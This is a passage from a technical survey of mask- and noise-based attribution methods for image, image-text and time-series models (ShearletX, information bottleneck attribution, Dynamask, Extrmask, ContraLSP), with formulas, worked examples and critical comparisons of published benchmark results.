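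$$L = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_c\bigl(T^{-1}(m\odot T(x_0) + (1-m)\odot u)\bigr)\bigr] + \lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert T^{-1}(m\odot T(x_0))\rVert_1$$

The last term penalizes brightness left in the explanation. This removes the blurry areas that CartoonX leaves behind because they add little to its penalty, so smooth areas stay only if the classifier needs them. In one example, ShearletX separated a harp from the child playing it, which a smooth region could not do.

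The mask has 49 values per pixel, or about 3.2 million for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. That is far more than the pixel masks that produced artifacts, so the protection must come from what the coefficients can represent rather than from a small number of mask values. In a uniform patch of sky, every fine-scale coefficient is zero and stays zero when multiplied by a mask value, so the mask cannot create stripes there as a pixel mask can. Kolek and colleagues prove that masking shearlet coefficients never creates a new edge in a continuous image.

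Digital images have a smallest scale, so the proof holds only approximately. A row of pixels 0, 0, 0, 8 has the wavelet coefficients 2, −2, 0 and −4. Setting the −2 to zero turns the row into 2, 2, −2, 6, which has a step between the second and third pixels, where the original was flat.

Kolek and colleagues therefore measure invented edges directly. An edge detector marks the edge pixels in the original image and in the explanation, and the hallucination score is

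$$\mathrm{HS} = \frac{\text{edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image}}{\text{edge pixels in the image}}$$

The score is the number of new edge pixels in the explanation divided by the number of edge pixels in the photograph. If a photograph has 1,000 edge pixels and its explanation has 300, of which 20 are new, the score is 0.02. Kolek and colleagues computed it for 500 ImageNet images and the network ResNet-18. Pixel masks without a smoothness penalty scored extremely high, and one of them produced a barn that was not in the photograph. Fong and colleagues' smooth masks scored almost zero. ShearletX scored moderately higher than the smooth masks on average, but its highest scores were far below those of the unconstrained masks. Kolek and colleagues judge that a score around 0.01 means very few visible invented edges. Their plots also mark 0.2, where the new edges amount to a fifth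 of the original ones.

The score counts only new edges, so it does not penalize an explanation that disrupts the network by deleting texture or changing a colour. ShearletX, however, can distort colours that the classifier does not need. The edge detector also uses shearlets, so it would be worth checking the score with another detector.

The smooth masks are best by this measure alone. ShearletX's advantage is on a second measure, the retained share of the class probability divided by the retained share of the image's information, where it beat smooth masks under all three ways of measuring information. But this ratio rewards extreme sparsity. Keeping 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9, and so does keeping 45% with 5%. The unconstrained pixel masks scored highest of all in one of the three versions, so the ratio means little without the hallucination score.

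ShearletX took 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 seconds for smooth masks and 0.13 seconds for Grad-CAM. The gradient-based initialization that Uendes and colleagues tested would reduce ShearletX's time considerably.

### Segments as building blocks

A segmentation model can supply blocks that follow the objects in the picture. *Optimization-based Uncertainty Attribution Via Learning Informative Perturbations* (Wang, Biswas and Ji, 2024) uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects and their parts. The method explains a network's uncertainty instead of a class score, so it searches for regions that make the prediction more certain when blurred. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction of five separately trained networks. For two classes, entropy is 1 bit when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and about 0.08 bits when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

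SAM first divides the image into segments, each with an initial 0.5 probability of being blurred. At every step, the search draws a nearly binary value for each segment and blurs the selected ones. It adjusts the probabilities and the blur width together to reduce the entropy plus a penalty for each selected segment. FIDO searches over probabilities in a similar way, but uses grid cells instead of segments. Other methods rank segments by greedy search, without gradients.

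To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced a square patch of each test image with the same patch from a training image and kept the 500 images per dataset whose uncertainty rose most. They measured how well the best-fitting box of the same size overlapped the planted patch. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the overlap was 0.333 for a mask with one value per pixel and 0.648 with SAM segments. Learning the blur raised it to 0.675, and the on-or-off sampling raised it to 0.713. Most of the gain comes from the segments. KernelSHAP, a method that fits a linear model to random edits, improved almost as much when it used the segments, from 0.324 to 0.676.

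The test suits segments, because a pasted square has a sharp outline that SAM can find. On the larger images of PartImageNet, the advantage nearly disappeared. Segment masks had an overlap of 0.633, against 0.619 for a gradient method, and the gradient method found more of the patches with an overlap above 0.5 (69.5% against 63.5%). Wang and colleagues ran their faithfulness test only with pixel masks, so it gives no evidence about the segment version.

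### What the blocks decide in advance

| Method | Values the search adjusts | What the explanation cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth grid mask | about 1,000 | Detail finer than the smoothing kernel |
| Contour | 13 | Holes, thin objects, separate pieces |
| CartoonX | about 65,000 | A clear boundary between used and unused areas |
| ShearletX | about 3.2 million | A region of known size |
| Segments | One per segment | Evidence in only part of a segment |

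Because the mask is built from SAM's segments, part of the explanation is fixed before the classifier has any influence on it. If the classifier recognizes a dog by its nose and SAM outlines the head as one piece, the mask must include the whole head or none of it. A reader may then conclude that the classifier uses heads, which seems more natural than using noses, although that grouping came from SAM. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on SAM's accuracy, but think it can still work when the segments are imperfect.

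Restricting a mask's building blocks can still leave artifacts. A segment that follows a bird's outline exactly leaves a bird-shaped patch when the search blurs it. Lindl and colleagues found the same problem with LIME's patches. Smooth masks and contours have the opposite problem of including nearby background.

Comparing one of these masks with a less restricted mask of the same area shows how much the restriction lowers the preserved score. If a contour covering 20% of the image preserves far less of the score than a fine grid mask covering 20%, then either the contour missed real evidence or the grid mask found an artifact. Repeating the comparison with a different replacement for the removed pixels helps to distinguish these two cases.

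## Information bottleneck attribution: optimized noise in hidden layers

Methods that build masks from contours, wavelets or segments still edit the image, and they usually penalize the amount of it they keep. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) instead edits the activations in a hidden layer and penalizes the information that passes through. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) replace these activations with as much noise as possible while preserving the prediction. The resulting map shows how many bits still pass at each location.

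### Mutual information and the bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, the result of a fair coin toss might be sent down a line. If the result always arrives intact, the received message carries 1 bit about the coin. If the line replaces it with the result of a new toss, the message carries 0 bits. If the line randomly flips the result 11% of the time, the message carries about half a bit.

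For an original signal $H$ and its noisy version $Z$, the definition is

$$I[H;Z] = \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Z \mid h)\,\Vert\,P(Z)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. Here it compares the distribution of the noisy signal $Z$ for a particular $h$ with the distribution of $Z$ overall. If $Z$ does not depend on $h$, the two distributions match and the information is zero.

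An information bottleneck compresses $H$ into a $Z$ that is still useful for predicting a label $Y$. It maximizes

$$I[Y;Z] - \beta\, I[H;Z]$$

The best bottleneck lets the whole signal through when $\beta = 0$ and blocks all of it when $\beta$ is very large. For values in between, it keeps the parts of the signal that help the prediction most per bit.

### Ten steps of noise for one photograph

IBA applies this trade-off to a trained network whose weights stay fixed. For ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues chose a layer with 512 channels of 28 by 28 activations, which is 401,408 numbers. They first estimated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each activation over many images. Each activation $h$ then gets its own mask value $m$, and the later layers receive

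$$z = m h + (1-m)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

This is the same mixture that the noise operator applies to images, except that the noise matches the usual range of the activation it replaces. The later layers therefore receive values of a typical size, but they may receive them in unusual combinations, because the noise is independent for each activation while real activations depend on one another.

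The loss is

$$L = -\log P_c(z) + \beta \sum_i D_i$$

where $P_c$ is the probability of the correct class and $D_i$ is the information cost of activation $i$. The search for one photograph works as follows:

1. Write each mask value as $m = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha)$ and start at $\alpha = 5$, which makes $m$ about 0.993, so nearly everything passes.
2. Smooth the mask with a Gaussian kernel.
3. Make 10 copies of the activations and mix each copy with different noise.
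4. Run the rest of the network on the copies, and compute the average loss and its gradient.
5. Adjust $\alpha$ with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 1, and return to step 2 until the search has taken 10 steps.
6. Add up the costs $D_i$ over the channels at each location, and enlarge the 28 by 28 result to the size of the photograph.

Ten steps are enough because Adam can move $\alpha$ by about 1 per step at this learning rate, so a mask value can fall from 0.993 to about 0.007. Schulz and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 divided by the number of activations, which makes the weighted penalty ten times the average unweighted penalty per activation. They also trained a second network to predict the noise mask in one pass, but it did worse in most tests.

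### The cost of one activation

For a given $h$, the mixture $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu + m(h-\mu)$ and standard deviation $(1-m)\sigma$. If nothing passed, $z$ would follow the noise distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The cost is the divergence of the first distribution from the second. For a normal distribution with mean $a$ and standard deviation $b$, the divergence from one with mean $c$ and standard deviation $d$ is

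$$\frac12\left[\frac{b^2 + (a-c)^2}{d^2} - 1\right] + \ln\frac{d}{b}$$

Let $s = (h-\mu)/\sigma$ be the number of standard deviations between the activation and its mean. Substituting the two distributions gives

$$D = -\ln(1-m) + \frac{(1-m)^2 + m^2 s^2}{2} - \frac12$$

For an activation two standard deviations from its mean with half its signal kept, $s = 2$ and $m = 0.5$. The KL divergence is $0.693 + 0.625 - 0.5 = 0.818$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to 1.18 bits.

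| Share of signal kept | Cost in bits, activation at its mean | Cost in bits, two standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.95 |
| 0.99 | 5.92 | 8.75 |

An area penalty is the same for every pixel, whereas this penalty is higher for unusual activations. An activation at its mean is still penalized, because transmitting it rules out other values. The penalty grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1, so the optimization strongly favors adding at least a little noise everywhere.

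By this formula, the information term should average 5.0 nats per activation at the start of the search, but Schulz and colleagues report 2.5. Their implementation may scale the term differently, so the scaling is worth checking before comparing bits across implementations.

### Why the total is an upper bound

Exact mutual information requires the overall distribution $P(Z)$, which depends on the activations for every possible image. Schulz and colleagues replace it with $Q$, the product of the independent noise distributions. Inside the logarithm, $P(Z \mid h)/P(Z)$ equals $P(Z \mid h)/Q(Z)$ divided by $P(Z)/Q(Z)$. Averaging over images and noise then gives

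$$\mathbb{E}_h\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Z \mid h)\,\Vert\,Q)\bigr] = I[H;Z] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Z)\,\Vert\,Q\bigr)$$

The left side is the penalty the search uses. The last term is a divergence, which cannot be negative, so on average the penalty is at least as large as the true information. The gap widens when activations depend on one another. If two channels always respond identically, the penalty includes the full amount for both, although the second adds little information to the first.

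The bound can be very loose. Schulz and colleagues report that it averages 0.098 per activation for ResNet-50 at the default $\beta$. If the unit is nats, that adds up to about 57,000 bits for one photograph, while naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10. The bits in an IBA map therefore measure how much signal the mask lets through, which can be far more than the classifier needs to choose a label. Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing regions, inputs and models, but comparisons within one map are the safest because the looseness of the bound can differ between networks and layers.

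### What zero bits guarantees

An activation has zero bits only when $m = 0$, and the later layers then receive pure noise in its place. If a region has zero bits and the network still predicts the label, Schulz and colleagues guarantee that the information there is not necessary for the prediction. They add that the network may still use that information when there is no noise.

In the photograph of two Pomeranians, one dog can therefore get zero bits although the unmodified network may well respond to both. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard some evidence in images with several objects of the same kind, and that maps can vary slightly between runs. *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2021), a study of Covid-19 images, reports that IBA tends to underestimate the region that contributes to a diagnosis, and attributes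 this to the minimization of information.

The guarantee about low values in a map also requires the network to still predict the correct label with the noise added. After the search, ResNet-50 did so for 98.4% of the images with the default $\beta$, but for only 42.7% with a $\beta$ ten times higher.

The 98.4% is well above the network's ordinary accuracy of 76.0%. The search minimizes the loss for the correct label, so it also adds noise to evidence for competing classes. Where the network made a mistake, the map shows what could support the right answer instead of what led to the wrong one. Explaining the mistake requires running the search for the predicted class. Because the search uses the label to choose the mask, the pattern of noise could itself push the network towards that label. The information term does not measure this effect, so it cannot rule out an adversarial artifact.

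### From hidden locations to pixels

Schulz and colleagues' guarantee applies to hidden activations, but the map is displayed over the input image, and hidden locations do not correspond exactly to pixels. Suppose a row of three pixels has values 0, 1 and 0. Hidden location A adds pixels 1 and 2, hidden location B adds pixels 2 and 3, and the score equals A. The search can replace B with noise without affecting the score. If the map places A over pixel 1 and B over pixel 2, pixel 2 gets zero bits. But setting pixel 2 to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0, because A also depends on it.

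Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale. In the usual version of ResNet-50, each location in the chosen layer depends on a square of 91 by 91 pixels, but the enlarged map assigns that location's bits to a patch of roughly 8 by 8 pixels. A pixel with zero bits can therefore affect many locations that still carry information. The guarantee covers a pixel only if every location within about 45 pixels of it has zero bits. In maps with large empty areas, pixels far from the object may meet this condition, but pixels along the object's border never do. The only direct way to test those border pixels is to edit the photograph.

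### The grid pattern

Without the smoothing in step 2, the mask for an early layer of ResNet-50 develops a regular grid. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to pooling and strided convolutions, which skip part of their input as they shrink the activation maps. If a layer uses only every second position in each direction, the search can put pure noise in the other three quarters of the positions without changing the score.

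The grid therefore correctly shows which activations the next layer uses, but a reader would mistake it for a pattern in the photograph. Smoothing the mask during the search prevents the grid. Of the three kernels tested, one with a width of one hidden location worked best. Smoothing the finished map would not have the same effect, because smoothing during the search also averages the gradient over neighbouring locations. The drawback of smoothing during the search is that positions the network ignores receive some bits from their neighbours.

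### How the maps score

Schulz and colleagues tested how well the maps locate objects on 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which the labelled box covers less than a third of the image. If the box contains $n$ pixels, the score is the share of the map's $n$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside it. They also measured the area between the degradation curves for most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first order, where a larger area is better. The main competing method was Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM's coarse map with guided backpropagation, a finer method that modifies the gradient.

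| Method | Boxes, ResNet-50 | Degradation, ResNet-50, 8-pixel tiles | Degradation, ResNet-50, 14-pixel tiles | Boxes, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.419 |
| IBA, lower $\beta$ | 0.606 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.566 |
| IBA, default $\beta$ | 0.620 | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.593 |

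IBA's box score on ResNet-50 is 0.620, well above the 0.468 of the next best method. On degradation, IBA is about level with Guided Grad-CAM, scoring slightly lower with larger tiles (0.573 against 0.577) and slightly higher with smaller ones. Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by searching for the best degradation score, while the other methods ran with their published settings, so the tie is less favourable to IBA than it looks. The tuning did not target the box score, but that score measures agreement with human labels.

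They also ran the weight-randomization check that Fong and colleagues had applied to extremal perturbations. Randomizing only the final layer lowered the structural similarity between the original and new IBA maps by about 0.4 on average over 200 images. Guided backpropagation maps stayed similar even when much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so a good degradation score does not prove that all the detail in a map depends on what the network learned.

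### Moving the bottleneck to the input

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, identified a trade-off in choosing the layer for the bottleneck. Activations in a deep layer fit the assumption of normal distributions better, but the resulting map is coarse and needs more enlarging. In an early layer, the assumption leads to an overestimate of the information, so the search removes too much. As they moved the bottleneck towards the input of VGG16, a broom in one photograph gradually vanished from the map.

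Their method, InputIBA, uses the deep layer to guide a mask on the pixels:

1. Run ordinary IBA at a deep layer to find which activations matter.
2. Find a noisy mask on the image that produces the same distribution of activations at that layer. A generative adversarial network does this, with one part proposing masked images and the other trying to distinguish their activations from the target.
3. Use the masked image from step 2 in place of the plain noise distribution $Q$, and optimize a final pixel mask for 60 steps.

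If $g$ is a pixel's mask value from step 2 and $m$ its final value, the cost becomes

$$D = \ln\frac{1-gm}{1-m} + \frac{(1-m)^2 + s^2m^2(1-g)^2}{2(1-gm)^2} - \frac12$$

With $g = 0$ this is the original formula, and the penalty in the earlier example ($s = 2$, $m = 0.5$) is 0.82 nats. The penalty falls to 0.35 nats with $g = 0.5$ and to zero with $g = 1$, so the final search can keep a pixel with little penalty if the deep layer needed it. This corrects the overestimate and avoids enlarging a hidden map, but it also carries over the choices of the first search. If that search dropped one of the two Pomeranians, the pixel mask will tend to drop it too. The bits also no longer have a simple meaning, since a pixel can pass in full with no penalty.

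Zhang and colleagues scored the maps on 1,000 images by how much of their intensity fell inside the labelled box at a range of cutoffs. InputIBA scored 0.476, compared with 0.356 for IBA and 0.421 for extremal perturbations. Finely detailed maps score higher on this metric, and InputIBA was designed to produce them. They also retrained a network on small photographs with each method's highest-ranked pixels removed. On this test, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than both bottleneck methods, but smoothing the InputIBA maps closed the gap. InputIBA took 24 seconds per image.

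The location problem is worst in recurrent text models, because each hidden state mixes in earlier words. In Zhang and colleagues' test, IBA marked nearly every word of a film review as important. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) adapted IBA to language transformers in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*.

### Images paired with captions

A model such as OpenAI's CLIP has no fixed list of classes. One network turns an image into a vector, another does the same for a text, and training on 400 million pairs brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, therefore replaced the class probability with the match between the two vectors. For vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1,

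$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

so bringing the noisy image's vector close to the caption's is the same as raising their cosine similarity. The search, called M2IB, otherwise keeps IBA's 10 steps and 10 copies. A separate bottleneck in the text network gives a map over the words.

M2IB also changes the noise, drawing it with mean 0 and an adjustable standard deviation, and compares the result with a normal distribution of standard deviation 1. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5, a feature that is pure noise still scores 0.32 nats. M2IB therefore loses the clearest advantage of the original scale, on which zero bits marks a feature that carries no information.

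On chest X-rays, M2IB's maps overlapped the marked findings by 22.6%, against 21.7% for the best other method. Its lead was larger when Wang and colleagues removed the highest-rated parts of the X-rays, continued training the model on what was left, and measured the loss on intact images. The loss rose by 38.7% with M2IB and 25.5% with the next-best method. For short captions, RISE and KernelSHAP sometimes did better on tests of the similarity score, since they can try a large share of the possible word masks. Wang and colleagues warn that the maps are sensitive to the settings and sometimes cover only part of an object, such as a bridge. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) found that the parts M2IB selected preserved less of the match as $\beta$ rose, on all three datasets it tested.

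M2IB also assumes that the caption describes the image. If it does not, the search still raises the similarity as far as it can and highlights something. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call the result a forced explanation. Their method trains an extra branch to estimate how unreliable each image-caption pair is, then adds more noise to unreliable pairs and puts less weight on matching them. They tested it on photographs that each had one accurate caption and two altered ones, and measured how much the explanation overlapped with the labelled object.

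| Caption | M2IB | TIB |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 14.2% | 16.3% |
| Selectively biased | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| Perturbed | 8.7% | 11.8% |

TIB's lead grows as the captions get worse, which fits its purpose. However, TIB already leads by about two points with accurate captions, so its handling of mismatches cannot explain the whole lead. Overlap is low for both methods.

### Vision transformers

Choosing a layer is harder in a vision transformer because its tokens exchange information through attention in every layer. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, applied IBA at different depths and got different explanations of the same prediction. For one photograph, the map highlighted a barrel at an early layer, then the top of the wheels, then the bottom. No layer stood out when they checked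 which one gave the best insertion and deletion scores for each image.

CoIBA puts a bottleneck in many layers at once and gives each token a single mask value, shared across those layers and all channels. For the standard model size, the bottlenecks run from layer 4 to layer 12. The loss averages the information term over the layers, using the same kind of upper bound for each. The search takes 0.062 seconds, about as long as IBA at a single layer (0.060 seconds).

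Hong and colleagues conclude that whatever the mask discards is unnecessary in every targeted layer. This claim is stronger than IBA's because the noise is applied to a token in all of these layers at once. But it concerns tokens from layer 4 onwards, and other tokens can already have absorbed a patch's information in the earlier layers. Attention can carry that information across the whole image in a single layer, so inferring which pixels matter from which hidden locations matter is less safe here than in ResNet-50.

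Hong and colleagues report that CoIBA scored higher overall than IBA (89.8 against 80.8) on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose distinguishing parts are known. IBA did better at finding parts that preserve the prediction when kept (97.8 against 94.2) and parts that change it when removed (94.4 against 91.4). CoIBA's advantage came mostly from assigning the right parts to the right class when an image contained parts of two species, where it scored 98.2 against 71.7. Results on locating objects varied between transformers. IBA scored higher on ViT-B (0.297 against 0.248), while CoIBA scored higher on DeiT-B.

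Whether CoIBA's guarantee applies depends on $\beta$. ViT-B kept the correct label for 98.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly when $\beta = 1$, but for only 15.2% when $\beta = 10$. The table of settings in the paper's supplement lists $\beta = 10$, but the discussion there supports $\beta = 1$, so a user should confirm that the model keeps the correct label before trusting a low value in the map.

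All these methods add a bottleneck to a network that is already trained. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) instead trains a vision transformer with bottlenecks on the information that attention passes between tokens. The network learns to work within this limit, so the noise is no longer outside its training distribution, but the method cannot explain a network already trained without bottlenecks.

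## Masks over time: explaining predictions from time series

Many clinical and financial models take a time series as input, in the form of a table with one row for each time step and one column for each variable. A common test case is a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital, using 31 variables such as blood pressure and lactate over 48 hourly time steps. A mask for one of its predictions has 1,488 values, one for each cell of the table.

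A smoothness penalty on the mask makes sense only along the time axis of such a table. Successive hours tend to be similar, but the order of the columns is arbitrary, so penalizing differences between the mask values for heart rate and the variable in the next column would be meaningless. Even along time, the penalty can do harm, because a single abnormal reading may determine the prediction.

Choosing a value for a masked cell is also harder. Replacing a blood pressure reading with zero would imply that the patient is dead. If the data are normalized, zero is the average over all patients, so it represents a typical patient rather than a missing measurement. Using the patient's own average removes changes over time but keeps the overall level, which may be the evidence for the prediction.

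### Dynamask

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, fill a removed cell with values of the same variable at nearby times. Their method, Dynamask, offers a Gaussian blur over time, an average over a window on both sides of the cell, and an average over past values only, which suits forecasting. The two-sided average over $W$ steps in each direction is

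$$\mu_{t,i} = \frac{x_{t-W,i} + \dots + x_{t,i} + \dots + x_{t+W,i}}{2W+1}$$

where $x_{t,i}$ is variable $i$ at time $t$. Suppose a heart rate reads 80, 80, 120, 80, 80 and $W=1$. Removing the three middle readings turns each of them into 93, so the spike spreads out without disappearing. If a patient's lactate is high but constant for all 48 hours, removing it changes nothing. The mask can then leave lactate out even if the network relies on it.

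For a table of mask values $m$, Dynamask minimizes

$$L = L_e(m) + \lambda_a\lVert\mathrm{vecsort}(m)-r_a\rVert^2 + \lambda_c\sum_{t,i}|m_{t+1,i}-m_{t,i}|$$

The term $L_e$ measures how far the output for the masked series differs from the original output. The second term is the sorting-based area loss from extremal perturbations, and the third penalizes jumps in the mask over time. Keeping one isolated reading adds 2 to the jump sum, the same as keeping ten in a row, so the penalty per reading is ten times higher for the isolated one. Crabbé and van der Schaar present the jump penalty as optional. As with extremal perturbations, the user can try several areas and report the smallest one that keeps the error below a threshold.

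The first test of Dynamask used a function whose relevant cells were known. The input was a table of 50 variables by 50 time steps, and the output at a few chosen times was the sum of the squares of some variables. Each method's scores were precision (the share of selected cells that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant cells that are selected), averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. When only a few times mattered, Dynamask had a recall of 0.68, against 0.14 to 0.16 for four other methods. Precision was 0.99 or 1.00 for all five.

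Integrated gradients and Dynamask both identify the relevant cells, so the gap in their recall mostly reflects how they scale their scores. Averaged over all cutoffs, recall equals the mean score of the relevant cells. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one. If the reference is zero, each relevant cell's score here is the square of its value. A cell with value 1 then scores one ninth as much as a cell with value 3, which lowers the mean even though every relevant cell ranks above every irrelevant one. Dynamask's area loss pushes the scores of the selected cells towards 1, which raises this mean and makes the map easier to read.

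The second test, State, is harder. A hidden state switches between two values over 200 time steps and determines which of two variables sets the label at each step, while a third variable is irrelevant. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a recurrent network, which reads the steps in order and carries a memory forward, on 800 of these series. One third of the cells are actually important. Dynamask marked 32% as important, and integrated gradients marked 87%. On the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on how the cells are ranked, Dynamask scored 0.85 and integrated gradients 0.79.

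### Learning what to put in the gap

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, argues that replacing masked values with local averages suits images better than time series with long-range patterns. In his example, a series has regular spikes followed by one larger spike. Smoothing away the third regular spike breaks the pattern and may change the output, even though that spike has no special importance. It would be better to replace it with another regular spike.

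His method, which later papers call Extrmask, therefore trains a small recurrent network $g$ to produce the replacement while it optimizes the mask:

$$\tilde{x} = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot g(x), \qquad L = \lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert g(x)\rVert_1 + L_e$$

The second penalty is there to stop $g$ from copying the series. If $g$ did copy it, the replacement would contain all the evidence, and an empty mask, which shows none of that evidence, would still give a perfect prediction.

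Enguehard's experiment on State shows this failure. Recall was only 0.08 with $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=0.1$, so the mask was nearly empty. It rose to 0.75 with $\lambda_2=1$, the setting he uses. Raising $\lambda_2$ to 10 or 100 changed precision and recall by at most 0.01, so little leakage seems to remain on this dataset.

The incentive to leak remains at that setting. Keeping a cell adds a penalty of 1, while copying it through $g$ adds a penalty equal to the cell's absolute value. In normalized data, copying therefore adds a smaller penalty than keeping for any reading less than one standard deviation from the average. The *Source code for tint.attr.extremal_mask* also fits $g$ to the series being explained, for 100 passes by default, which makes copying easier to learn.

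The clinical test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Nobody knows which cells are relevant in these records, so Enguehard removed the 20% of cells that each method ranked highest and counted how many predictions stayed the same. Fewer unchanged predictions indicate a better method. He filled the removed cells with either the patient's average over time or zeros, and also tested a version of his method that always uses zeros in place of $g$.

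| Method | Unchanged, filled with patient average | Unchanged, filled with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Dynamask | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Extrmask with zeros | 98.1% | 95.1% |
| Extrmask, $g$ reads past values | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Extrmask, $g$ reads past and future | 98.1% | 94.3% |

Most of the improvement over Dynamask comes without any learned replacement. Enguehard suggests that many measurements hardly vary during a stay, so Dynamask removes little information by replacing them with averages from the same patient, while replacing them with zero moves the patient to the average of the whole dataset. All the differences are small in absolute terms, and at least 94% of the network's predictions stayed the same even with a fifth of the table removed.

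Enguehard also found that the masks put most weight on the last hours. For patients whom the network expected to die, hiding the first measurements had little effect on the prediction, while hiding the last 12 reversed it in every case. This confirms that the network depends on those hours. But if the hidden values are replaced with an average, the edited table describes a patient whose condition has returned to normal, and those normal values may cause part of the reversal.

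### Contrastive replacements

In *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the existing replacements for masked values fail in one of two ways. Zeros and averages can give the series a shape the network never saw in training. Blurred and learned replacements can stay so close to the original that they still reveal its class.

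Their method, ContraLSP, trains the replacement network to produce something that resembles a different kind of series:

1. Produce a replacement for every series in the dataset.
2. Split the replacements into two groups by their distance from one another, without using class labels.
3. For each replacement, compare its average distance to members of the other group with its distance to the nearest members of its own.
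4. Penalize it unless it is closer to the other group by a margin of 1, and penalize large values as well.

The printed loss subtracts the margin where this description would add it, presumably because of a sign error.

In the method's "locally sparse" mask, each cell of each series has its own gate, $m=\min(1,\max(0,\mu+\epsilon))$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise during the search and zero afterwards. Cutting the value off at 0 and 1 makes many gates fully closed or fully open. The area penalty is the expected number of open gates. Instead of a penalty on jumps, another small network adjusts $\mu$ to follow trends in the series.

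A replacement drawn towards the other group adds evidence for a different outcome, so it is not neutral. The mask then shows which cells distinguish this series from those in the other group, which is narrower than showing which cells the network needs. Liu and colleagues concede that the contrast may also be too weak without labels.

On a test like Dynamask's first one, with few relevant times, recall was 0.67 for Dynamask, 0.88 for Extrmask and 0.97 for ContraLSP. When half of the relevant cells followed a different formula from the rest, recall was 0.51, 0.83 and 0.94, respectively. On MIMIC-III, with 20% of the cells set to zero, the network kept 97.6% of its predictions for Dynamask, 94.3% for Extrmask and 92.8% for ContraLSP.

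The contrastive loss seems to contribute little to these results. When Liu and colleagues removed it, precision on State fell from 0.90 to 0.88 and recall from 0.81 to 0.80, changes within the variation between runs. Removing the trend network lowered precision to 0.77. The experiments therefore support the gates and the trend network much better than they support the argument about leakage.

*TimeX++* (2024) takes a different approach to leakage, which it calls the signaling issue. It trains a generator to build a new series around the explanation and penalizes departures from the distribution of the real data.

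### One benchmark, four sets of scores

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, reran many of these methods. Together with the earlier papers, that gives four sets of results on State. Each entry shows precision, then recall.

| Tested by | Dynamask | Extrmask | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | 0.88, 0.70 | not yet published | 0.49, 0.50 |
| Enguehard | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.89, 0.78 | 0.93, 0.44 |
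| Liu and colleagues | 0.36, 0.79 | 0.87, 0.77 | 0.95, 0.32 |
| Jang and colleagues | 0.34, 0.51 | 0.56, 0.01 | 0.94, 0.33 |

Dynamask has the best precision in its own paper but the worst of the three methods in the last two papers. Enguehard attributes the differences from the 2021 results to a few issues in the original implementation. Extrmask's recall of 0.01 in the last row means that its mask was almost empty, which looks more like a failed search or unsuitable penalty weights than a fair measure of the method. Each new method looks strongest in the paper that introduced it, so a reader of only one of the four papers would misjudge at least one competitor.

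### The dispute over clinical metrics

Jang and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies even when every implementation is correct. Some cells support a prediction and others oppose it. Suppose the network gives a patient a 0.6 probability of death. Removing a high lactate value lowers the probability to 0.4, and then removing a normal blood pressure value, which had counted against death, raises it back to 0.6. Both cells matter, but removing them together changes nothing, so a method that finds them gets no credit on the usual test.

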